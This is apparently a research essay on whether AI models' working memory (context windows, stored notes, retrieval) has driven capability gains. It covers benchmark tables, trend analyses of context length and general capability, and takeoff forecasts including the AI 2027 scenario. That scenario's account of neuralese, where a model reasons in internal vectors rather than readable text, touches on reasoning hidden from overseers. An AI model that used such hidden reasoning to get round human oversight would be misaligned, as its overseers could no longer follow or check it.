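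Inspecting the lessons showed that the model had gone wrong by merging puzzles that needed different methods or dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one bad entry led an agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product, and deleting that entry raised the agent's success rate. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, an automated search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt instructed the model to treat its stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with its own reasoning.

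Stronger models still had this problem when they had full control over their own files. The table gives the share of 50 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The fall from the best score looks worse than it is, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Each puzzle is worth two points, and chance could easily move a score by six or seven. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. After 400 steps of experience, one model scored eight points higher, one scored the same, and two scored ten points lower. None of the four made a large, lasting gain from a long period of note-taking.

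Simple methods also do best on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether systems improve over sequences of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranks first, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scores 0.185 and costs more to run.

Original records take up much more room than lessons, and they keep growing. A larger window helps because it lets a system put off summarising them, or avoid it. Smith attributed the same advantage, on a far larger scale, to a system that holds all its data at once.

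### Padding a prompt to 790,000 tokens

Keeping everything would help little if the extra length reduced accuracy as much as bad lessons do. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filling the prompt with other ARC-AGI puzzles, either unsolved or with their solutions, and ran each condition ten times.

| Model | Puzzles added | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Unsolved | 44.2% at 99,000 tokens | 42.0% at 791,000 | −2.2 |
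| GPT-5.4 | Unsolved | 28.2% at 99,000 | 24.6% at 791,000 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved | 61.0% at 251,000 | 59.2% at 733,000 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved | 43.4% at 251,000 | 41.2% at 733,000 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Solved | 87.6% at 251,000 | 86.0% at 733,000 | −1.6 |

None of these changes is statistically significant by itself, but all five are negative, which suggests a small real loss. That loss is far smaller than the damage from rewriting. These models are also much more robust than the small ones in most of the padding experiments described earlier.

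Even the shorter prompts in this test were long, so it doesn't rule out harm from the first 99,000 tokens. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with no memory, compared with 28.2% with 99,000 tokens of unsolved puzzles. If the two figures are comparable, the first 99,000 tokens lowered the score by about ten points and the next 690,000 lowered it by fewer than four. This would fit Du and colleagues' finding that much of the harm from length appears early.

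In the rows with solutions, the shorter prompts contained 400 solved puzzles and the longer ones 1,200. Tripling the number of examples didn't improve any of the three models' results, although GPT-5.5 did about 17 points better with 400 solved puzzles than with 400 unsolved ones. Once the model had enough examples to learn what it could from them, room for more didn't help.

### When the facts change

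Notes can also become harmful without anyone rewriting them. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who tells an assistant that their best time for five kilometres is 27:12, and later says in passing, "beat my PB of 25:50". A memory that searches for similar text will typically return 27:12 as the runner's best time, because the older message states it more plainly. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that memories of this type returned outdated values 15% to 40% of the time on four sets of changing facts.

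Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, worked out when this makes memory worse than none. Suppose the system retrieves an outdated note with probability *r* and follows it with probability *f*, and suppose notes that are still correct raise its success rate by *b*. Memory then does net harm when

*r* × *f* > *b*.

If a system retrieves outdated notes 60% of the time and follows half of them, it loses 30 points, so its correct notes must add more than 30 points for memory to help. In a simulation where the right tool for each job was suddenly reversed, a memory that added notes but never withdrew them succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for no memory at all. A memory that withdrew notes after new evidence contradicted them reached 95%. A fixed program made the decisions in this simulation, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often a language model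 would follow an outdated note.

Ren and Zhang (2026) found a similar failure in language agents that use tools, in *When Nothing Announces the Change*. They altered databases and software between sessions without telling the agent. The success rate of an agent with an ordinary searchable memory fell from 83.4% to 18.4%, while an agent that solved each task from scratch managed 68.9%. The agent with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one for the agent without memory.

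Their remedy stores a short check with each note, and the software runs that check against the live data before the agent relies on the note. This raised the success rate after the changes to 70.6%, barely above the rate without memory, but each success cost about a quarter less. Here a well-designed memory mainly saved the agent from repeating work it could already do, which is useful but isn't a new capability.

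Overwriting damaged the lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it seems useful for facts that go out of date. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends memories that overwrite for addresses, schedules and other facts that people revise. It reports that when old and new values appear together, agents sometimes average them or pick the old one. But overwriting can also discard things an agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that received a warning after trying an invalid action. When agents rewrote their memory at each step, the warning remained in 26% of runs after two steps and in under 1% after five. Those agents repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that could only add to their notes.

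The two findings are compatible if systems replace a note only when new information contradicts it. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two rules for updating the same stored facts. The first rewrote a fact whenever new information extended or changed it, which led to 959 rewrites. The second rewrote a fact only when there was a logical conflict, which led to 301 rewrites and better answers on every measure. Replacing a phone number is safe because the old one is no longer useful, but rewording a lesson can remove a condition that still matters.

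### Memory size or skill in using it

An experiment must vary both size and skill to separate their effects. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests comes close. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, they gave two models different numbers of records from earlier attempts. The table shows success rates averaged over four runs.

| Records in the prompt | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
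| None | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| 16 | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| 32 | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| 64 | 79.8% | 89.0% |
| Full set | 81.9% | 91.1% |

The first 16 records brought the largest gain, and each doubling after that added five or six points until the gains shrank near the top. Neither model showed a sudden jump at any size. The curve resembles the log-linear gains from many-example prompting in 2024, and someone who knew the first few results could have predicted the next one quite well.

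The benefit of memory also depends on the model's skill. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini were almost equal without memory, but the full set of records raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 39.5 points and GPT-5-mini's by 31.3. With 32 records, GPT-5.4-mini scored about as well as GPT-5-mini did with the full set, so in this test using the better model helped at least as much as doubling the memory. The form of the memory made an even larger difference. When GPT-5.4-mini used lessons that three published methods had distilled from such records, it scored between 57% and 75%, below its score with just 16 records. Lessons worked better in some other settings. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one lesson-writing method and no more than 70% with the records.

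When memory is kept outside the context window, finding the right note seems to limit agents more than storing it. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tested agents on phone tasks that drew on both past records and the phone's current contents. Qwen3.8-Max completed 29.2% of the tasks without memory, 18.1% without the ability to search the phone, and 56.3% with both. Even if the two restricted versions completed entirely different tasks, together they completed only 47.3%. Apart from random variation between runs, the agent could therefore complete at least 9% of the tasks only by combining memory and search.

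Most of the memory systems in that study stored over 90% of the records needed for the tasks, but the agents recovered only about half. Perfect storage would have raised the share recovered to roughly 55% at best, while perfect retrieval would have raised it to 90%. Tasks that needed more records were harder. If an agent finds each record half the time, it finds all three that a task needs only 12.5% of the time. At 80% per record, it would find all three 51% of the time. When the researchers supplied the missing records directly, most of this added difficulty disappeared for the strong agents. An agent that gets steadily better at searching its notes could therefore improve quite quickly on tasks that depend on several of them, even if its memory stayed the same size.

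## Trends across model generations

If a larger working memory gives models new kinds of ability, general capability should have risen faster than usual with the releases that enlarged it. Checking this requires comparing releases rather than experimenting on a single model. A faster rise wouldn't establish that memory was the cause, because developers change many things between releases.

### Windows grew quickly, then stopped

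*The Context Length Observation* (Rickard, 2023) lists the context windows of OpenAI's models. GPT-1 accepted 512 tokens in 2018, and the limit doubled with each of the next three generations, reaching 4,096 with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Rickard described the pattern as one doubling a year, but the limit doubled about five times in 2023 alone, when GPT-4's window grew to 128,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached one million in early 2024 and two million by May, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached ten million in April 2025.

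Epoch AI estimated from data on 123 models released up to June 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 10- to 50-fold. The central estimate may be too high because Epoch AI fitted its line to every model whose window was among the ten longest at release. The first ten models in the data qualified automatically, including Llama 2 with only 4,000 tokens. Between Claude 2, with 100,000 tokens in July 2023, and Llama 4 Scout, the longest window grew about 14-fold a year.

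This growth then stopped among leading models. Thirty-fold yearly growth from one million tokens in mid-2025 would have produced context windows of about 160 million tokens by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a window of one million for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives one million for developers and 400,000 in Codex, its coding product, so the stated window can differ for the same model. Effective working memory kept growing by other means. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens and using its own notes to improve its work.

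Epoch AI concludes that the input length models can use was probably growing faster than their context windows, but the rate is very uncertain. It reported that the length at which top models reach 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months. Comparing only the best model at each end gives a 128-fold rise, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise is 21-fold. The 90% interval for the yearly rate runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

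Usable input length kept rising on harder tests. On the eight-passage version of MRCR, the longest input on which the best model scored above 80% went from 8,000 tokens in mid-2025 to about a million in September 2026. Usable length can't grow much further on this test until context windows get longer.

### Two measures of general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. No single benchmark works for the whole period, because a test hard enough for today's models would have given older ones a score near zero. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets around this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a related maths index, described in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance of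 a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

METR derives its time horizons from a similar curve, with the time a human expert needs in place of difficulty. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. These estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With the previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times, and the rest use estimates.

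To do well on this measure, an agent has to keep track of its own work, but it rarely needs to hold a huge document in memory. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that searching ten million words for specific details doesn't count as a long task, because many workers could divide it up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

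### Did capability jump when windows did?

In an early analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. Million-token windows arrived around the same time, which seems to support a link, but the models with the longest windows were not the ones leading that growth. The table compares some of these models with models that had shorter windows, using Epoch AI's index values from September 2026.

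| Longer window | Tokens | ECI | Shorter window | Tokens | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 2 million | 127.2 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128,000 | 128.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 2 million | 132.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 1 million | 144.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | 10 million | 130.5 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 1 million | 133.0 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 1 million | 137.5 | o3, April 2025 | 200,000 | 147.1 |

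The model with the shorter window scored higher in every pair. In May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was about three points below the trend line for leading models, despite having the longest window among them. The models in each pair also differ in many other ways. Maverick is larger than Scout, and o3 reasons at length before answering, while GPT-4.1 doesn't. Any benefit from the longer window was small enough for other differences to outweigh it, but the comparison doesn't show that a long window is useless.

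Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year. If longer stated windows had been driving that rise, it should have slowed once windows stopped growing, but it didn't. Usable length was still increasing, so it could still have had an effect.

### The break that came with reasoning models

The clearest break in trend came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

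The initial jump was modest by AI Impacts' standards. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of roughly 6 points a year. The change of pace mattered more, because by December 2026 the faster line is about 22 points above an extension of the slower one, which equals more than three years of progress at the old rate.

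Context windows did not change much at the break. o1-preview had the same 128,000-token window as GPT-4o. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers an even closer comparison, because its reasoning model R1 and its earlier model V3 share a base model and both have 128,000-token windows. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later, a 6.6-point gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. The main difference was reinforcement learning, which rewarded R1 for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning.

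Because a scratchpad is part of effective working memory, the break could count as evidence that memory matters. But Epoch AI points out that several changes came within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and the reasoning text itself. Aggregate trends can't show how much each contributed. The small-window experiments described earlier suggest that much of the benefit comes from extra steps and training.

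Longer windows may also have helped indirectly. Epoch AI notes that long-context models make it possible to scale up reinforcement learning, because they allow more reasoning and checking. A typical GPT-3.5 window of 4,096 tokens could not have held a 24,000-token chain of reasoning, but the 128,000-token windows of late 2023 could. On this account, longer windows removed an obstacle, and capability rose only when developers trained models to use the space. This would explain why the gain came almost a year after the 128,000-token windows, and why going from 128,000 tokens to a million brought no similar jump.

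The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that show it rely heavily on maths and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

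### Releases where memory and capability moved apart

Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the longest usable length in Epoch AI's 2025 data, but it was not the best at long tasks. In a forum post, tdko reported that METR estimated Gemini's time horizon at 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Even the larger of Epoch AI's two estimates for Opus 4's usable length was about 1/83 of Gemini's. METR's tasks also require an agent to use tools and recover from mistakes, and weakness at either could easily cancel out an advantage in reading long texts.

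Claude Opus's context window grew from 200,000 tokens in Opus 4 (May 2025) to one million in Opus 4.6 (February 2026), but the scores reported for Opus 4.6 don't establish that capability rose with it. Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR at about a million tokens, and AI Central gave its predecessor's score as 18.5%. Anthropic's system card shows that the lower score belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, not the previous Opus model. Sonnet 4.5 scored even lower, 10.8%, at 256,000 tokens, so length alone can't explain its low scores. The gap between the two models was much smaller on GraphWalks searches at a million tokens, where Opus 4.6 scored 41.2 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 25.6.

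Opus 4.6 also scored higher than Opus 4.5 on general measures, but by only slightly more than the trend predicts. The ECI rose from 150.0 to 155.0 in 73 days, compared with about 2.8 points at the usual rate. The new score was still about two points below the trend line for the leading models, so Opus 4.6 was catching up to it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with METR's January estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 89 days, the time horizon would have reached 12 hours about a month later. Even this small lead over the trend is uncertain, because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations between the two estimates and its interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to just over 12.

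Two models released a week apart in April 2026 show the separation more clearly. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 32.2% on MRCR at 512,000 to one million tokens. That is less than half of Opus 4.6's score. GPT-5.5's score in the same table is double GPT-5.4's. In the table below, the Opus 4.6 scores come from Anthropic's system card and the other long-context scores come from OpenAI.

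| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 76.0% | 32.2% | 36.6% | 74.0% |
| MRCR, 128,000 to 256,000 | 93.0% | 59.2% | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| GraphWalks search, 256,000 | 61.1% | 76.9% | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| ECI | 155.0 | 155.9 | 156.5 | 158.7 |

Both companies used the second version of MRCR with eight matching passages, and their length ranges differ only by rounding. OpenAI's table repeats Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6 on another test, so its figure for Opus 4.7 probably also comes from Anthropic. The table doesn't give the reasoning setting for the Opus 4.7 figure, but the setting made little difference for Opus 4.6, which scored 76.0% at maximum effort and 78.3% with a limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens.

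The context window didn't shrink between the two Opus releases, since Google Cloud lists one million input tokens for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently. LLM Reference's *Claude Opus 4.7* estimates that a million of the model's tokens hold about 555,000 words, rather than the usual 750,000 or so, which means the same text takes about a third more tokens. Some of the longest MRCR problems may therefore have been too long for the model. That can't explain the fall at 256,000 tokens, because problems of that length would fit easily even if they took a third more tokens.

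Despite this fall, Opus 4.7's index score, which measures general capability, rose slightly, by about one point. The model also improved on GraphWalks searches, assuming both companies used the same problems, and Anthropic reports that it was better than Opus 4.6 at using memory files. Since these two measures of memory improved, Opus 4.7 evidently got worse at picking out one passage among several similar ones, which is a much narrower change than a loss of working memory.

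GPT-5.5's index score rose by 2.2 points in 49 days, compared with the 1.9 expected from the trend. Its long-context scores rose much faster, with GraphWalks searches at a million tokens going from 9.4% to 45.4%. On other tests, the gains had little to do with how much text a task needed. One of the largest was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of short visual puzzles, where the score rose from 73.3% to 85.0%. The score on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about large collections of documents, went from 53.2% to 54.1%. On coding tasks that take a skilled person about 20 hours, the score rose from 68.5% to 73.1%.

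Index scores usually have 90% intervals of about two points either way, so they are too imprecise to rule out a small effect of memory in any one release. According to The Decoder, since February 2024 the top model has typically kept its lead for only about seven weeks, and the trend adds just under two points in that time. But if a change of about 40 percentage points on MRCR changed the index score by, say, ten points, Opus 4.7 should have scored well below Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 well above GPT-5.4, and neither did.

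### What a release differing only in memory would show

To isolate the effect of memory, a developer would have to release two versions of a model with the same weights and reasoning limit but different context windows. OpenAI came close in June 2023, when it offered GPT-4 with context windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Epoch AI's data include both versions but have no long-context scores for either.

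A tester could also run GPT-5.5 with a limit of 400,000 tokens and again with a limit of a million. Half of the tasks should fit in the smaller window and half should need more. Results on the first half should be the same in both runs, and any difference would mean that something other than memory had changed. On the other half, the tester could compare the full window with the smaller window plus notes and compaction. If the two did equally well, the longer window would save effort without making anything new possible. Repeating the test at several window sizes would show whether success rose gradually or jumped.

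A general index could easily miss the effect of a longer context window. Suppose one task in ten needs more than 400,000 tokens, and the longer window raises success on those tasks from 20% to 70%. The average over all tasks would rise by only five points, which would look like the gain from an ordinary release. Most established benchmarks use short questions, so the share of their tasks that could benefit is probably less than one in ten.

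METR's tasks have a related limitation in that they are self-contained, so that a skilled person new to the project can attempt them. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and knowledge of existing code. A larger memory could help most with the work these tasks leave out. The record since 2023 is therefore fairly good evidence that longer context windows did not cause a general jump in capability, but weaker evidence about jobs that depend on months of accumulated detail.

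## What the evidence means for takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. Forecasters estimate when it will start and how long it will last, and a larger working memory could change either estimate. Past releases provide little evidence of how working memory affects performance on jobs that require months of accumulated detail. AI research is such a job, and most takeoff forecasts depend on how soon AI can do it.

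Some forecasters think current systems lack the ability to learn from experience, and expect progress of every kind to speed up once systems have it. Others extrapolate a trend such as METR's time horizons, where better memory is one of many causes of steady growth. Several well-known quantitative models don't include memory.

### Learning on the job as the missing ability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the main thing holding language models back in office work is their lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after deployment. New employees become valuable over months as they build up context and learn from their failures, while a model starts each job afresh. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing notes for the next beginner, who could not learn to play from even the best notes.

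Patel expected human-like learning on the job to take until about 2032, later than many forecasts of human-level AI at the time. But he expected AI to become much more valuable very quickly once it could learn this way, because copies of a model could pool what they learned. A thousand copies that each worked for a week would together gather about 19 years of experience.

Some writers on the forum LessWrong argue that memory is already the limit whose removal would improve AI most. They think models reason well enough for much skilled work but fall short because they start each job without what they learned from earlier ones. Researchers could test this by giving a weaker model a memory that builds up over many jobs in one field and comparing it with a stronger model without one. If the writers are right, the weaker model should overtake the stronger one and keep pulling ahead.

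The memory experiments described earlier offer limited support for this. Records of past attempts helped on simulated household tasks, but by less and less as they accumulated. Four leading models that managed their own files made no large, lasting gain over 400 puzzles. Pooling would also require a system to merge lessons from many copies without damaging them, and GPT-5.4 did badly when it merged lessons from its own work.

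Poor judgement may limit AI systems as much as poor memory does. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. More storage would not directly correct these errors. Patel's side could reply that people acquire such judgement through experience, which a model without continual learning can't do.

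### Memory in AI 2027

The best-known takeoff scenario, *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, April 2025), includes two advances in learning and memory. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps training its model Agent-2 almost continuously from January 2027, producing new weights every day. In March, OpenBrain adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to create Agent-3.

Neuralese would let a model carry its thoughts forward without writing them as text. An ordinary transformer can return a result from its last layers to its first only by writing a token, which carries about 16.6 bits, or about as much as one of the several thousand numbers passed between layers. Feeding all of those numbers back to the early layers could carry over 1,000 times as much information. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of such numbers instead of written notes, and all the agents in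 a company or a type of job can share some of it.

This change increases how much information the model can pass from one step to the next, whereas a longer context window increases how much text it can look back on. Before the breakthrough, Agent-2 has already tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and thousands of its copies help to find the breakthrough. Agent-3 also gains a better training method at the same time, so even within the story the effect of memory alone is unclear.

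AI 2027 is tentative in its forecast about neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal vectors instead of text. According to the report, no leading company was known to have used neuralese in its best models. An ordinary model can learn to predict all the tokens of a known training text in parallel, but a model with neuralese has to process them one at a time. AI 2027 offers a guess that the benefit was still too small to justify the slower training, and expects that to change by April 2027. It also treats it as possible that AI will automate AI research while still reasoning mostly in plain English.

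### Models without a memory variable

Kokotajlo and Lifland's later forecasts rely on a quantitative model that has no separate variable for memory. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI would gain "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better memory can affect the forecast only indirectly, by lengthening time horizons or making AI software more efficient. Kokotajlo raises the possibility of including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend, which would cover a breakthrough in memory.

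The speed of takeoff in this model depends largely on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes more or less time than the one before. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. With the new model's median settings, each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 11 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 30 months at 1.2.

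A single improvement in memory would therefore make takeoff start earlier, but not necessarily make it faster. It would make takeoff faster only if it also shortened the later doublings, for example by letting AI researchers learn more from each experiment.

Compute-based models forecast AI progress from the computing power available for training. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE use comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. They then divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more computing power is needed to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, and gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034. A model by Davidson and Houlden focuses on how quickly AI software becomes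 more efficient. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes them, none of the three treats memory separately.

Dividing work into tasks shows how gaining a missing ability could make takeoff sudden. Suppose AI could do 90% of research work instantly, but people still had to do the 10% that depends on long experience. Research could then go at most ten times as fast. Automating the last 10% would remove that limit, so a modest improvement in memory could have a very large effect if memory was the only thing holding AI back.

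Changes to the forecasts since *AI 2027* have had little to do with memory. The December 2025 model put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the older model did. Its authors attribute about two of those years to a smaller boost from early automation, and the rest to limits on computing power and labour and to revised estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting group.

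Some forecasts from mid-2026 are based on company revenue or on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple version in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Better memory could shorten the doubling time, but so could anything else that makes coding agents more useful.

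The same update lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs by accounting for the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. Memory could avoid part of this delay, because a model can immediately use new knowledge placed in its context window, but a new algorithm would still require training.

### The case that gradual improvement is enough

Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible limits of current methods are their lack of continual learning and their need for large amounts of data. But he doubts that companies have to overcome either limit before AI can speed up research dramatically. Much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research if companies trained them on more varied and much longer tasks. Large file systems, frequent weight updates and quick training on new tasks might together make up for the lack of continual learning. The faster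 research could soon produce better memory methods.

Others expect continual learning to matter a great deal but think it needs no breakthrough. Existing memory systems have serious limits but already improve performance, so steady engineering might be enough. This view seems to fit the experiments better than the idea that one invention is missing, because records, searches, notes and longer windows all helped on some tasks, and each left plenty of room for improvement.

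Gradual progress in memory doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, since research could accelerate for other reasons. The order in which memory, reasoning and computing power improve may matter more. If useful but limited memory arrives early, people will see AI take over longer jobs in stages. If memory stays poor while reasoning and computing power keep improving, a later improvement in memory could bring several years of progress at once. Kokotajlo similarly thinks takeoff in general could be extremely fast if it comes late, because so much computing power will have built up by then.

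### Could very long contexts replace learning on the job?

Epoch AI argues that a long enough context window could replace much of continual learning. A model with months of its own work in context could avoid repeating mistakes and build on what had succeeded, with no change to its weights. Epoch AI estimates how much experience would fit in a context window if it were stored as screen recordings or as text and thought. For screen recordings, it assumes two images a second at 250 tokens each. For text and thought, it assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at 125 words a minute, the speed of speech. The total is 90,000 tokens a day, which it rounds to 100,000.

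| Tokens | Screen recording | Text and thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 35 million | 19 hours | About a year |
| 10 billion | Nearly 8 months | About 280 years |

The screen recordings in the table run day and night. Recording only eight-hour working days would take about 3.6 billion tokens a year, so ten billion tokens would cover nearly three years. A working year of recordings is still about 100 times as many tokens as a year of text and thought, so the argument depends heavily on how much of a job text can capture.

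Epoch AI accepts that written summaries may lose tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state. It suggests that models could use idle time to reorganise their experience, or store it in a trained KV cache instead of as text. Companies would also have to record much more of their employees' work in digital form. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-5.4 did better with original records than with lessons it wrote from them, which supports keeping the records. But those experiments used fewer than a million tokens, and tripling the number of solved puzzles in the prompt did not improve results further.

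Models also need to stay reliable over long periods. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, some models went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Users sometimes start a new chat because the model pays too much attention to its earlier mistakes, and a year of stored experience would contain many more mistakes.

Epoch AI also argues that long windows make better training possible. A model may work on a research project for months before it learns whether its strategy was any good. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, a developer has to run 100 attempts for a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, and each attempt needs a window long enough for the whole project. Long windows would also help models check long pieces of work and create realistic training tasks. Epoch AI thinks this could extend reasoning models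 to tasks lasting weeks or months. If so, longer windows would improve AI mainly through training, as they may already have done for the first reasoning models.

### How soon usable memory could reach a year of work

The time needed to reach a given length depends on the growth rate:

years = ln(target length ÷ current length) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

Starting from one million usable tokens, this gives the following results.

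| Target | 30-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million tokens, a year of text and thought | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 3.6 billion, a working year of screen recordings | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 billion | 2.7 years | 4.0 years | 8.4 years |

The forecast also depends on the starting point. On a hard search task, a model may be able to use only 200,000 tokens reliably. Reaching 35 million from there would take 1.5 years at 30-fold annual growth and 4.7 years at threefold.

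Stated context windows have stopped growing at about one million tokens, so thirty-fold growth now looks much too fast. A forecaster who expects the earlier growth to resume should have a reason, such as cheaper hardware or a new design.

Cost is a likely cause of the pause. Google DeepMind tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but didn't release it because it was too expensive to run. At Llama-3-70B's rate of storage, each user's 35-million-token cache would take up 11.5 terabytes, the entire memory of about 143 H100 chips. DeepSeek-V2's more compact design would need about 30. With ordinary attention, reading 35 million tokens from scratch would also take 1,225 times as many comparisons as reading one million. Developers can avoid much of this cost by keeping records on disk and retrieving a few at a time, but the system then depends on finding the right ones.

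Long tasks also slow down research on memory. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has pointed out that experiments are much harder to repeat and improve when a model takes three hours to respond instead of responding instantly, and called this "the strongest case for long timelines". A laboratory that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment can run 2,920 three-hour experiments in a year, but only 12 that last a month. Running many at once helps only when they don't depend on one another. Agents that finish a person's month of work in a day would ease the problem, but they couldn't speed up a test that must wait for events in the real world.

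### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI research has recently sped up at one leading company without any publicly known breakthrough in memory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and interviews with staff, concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

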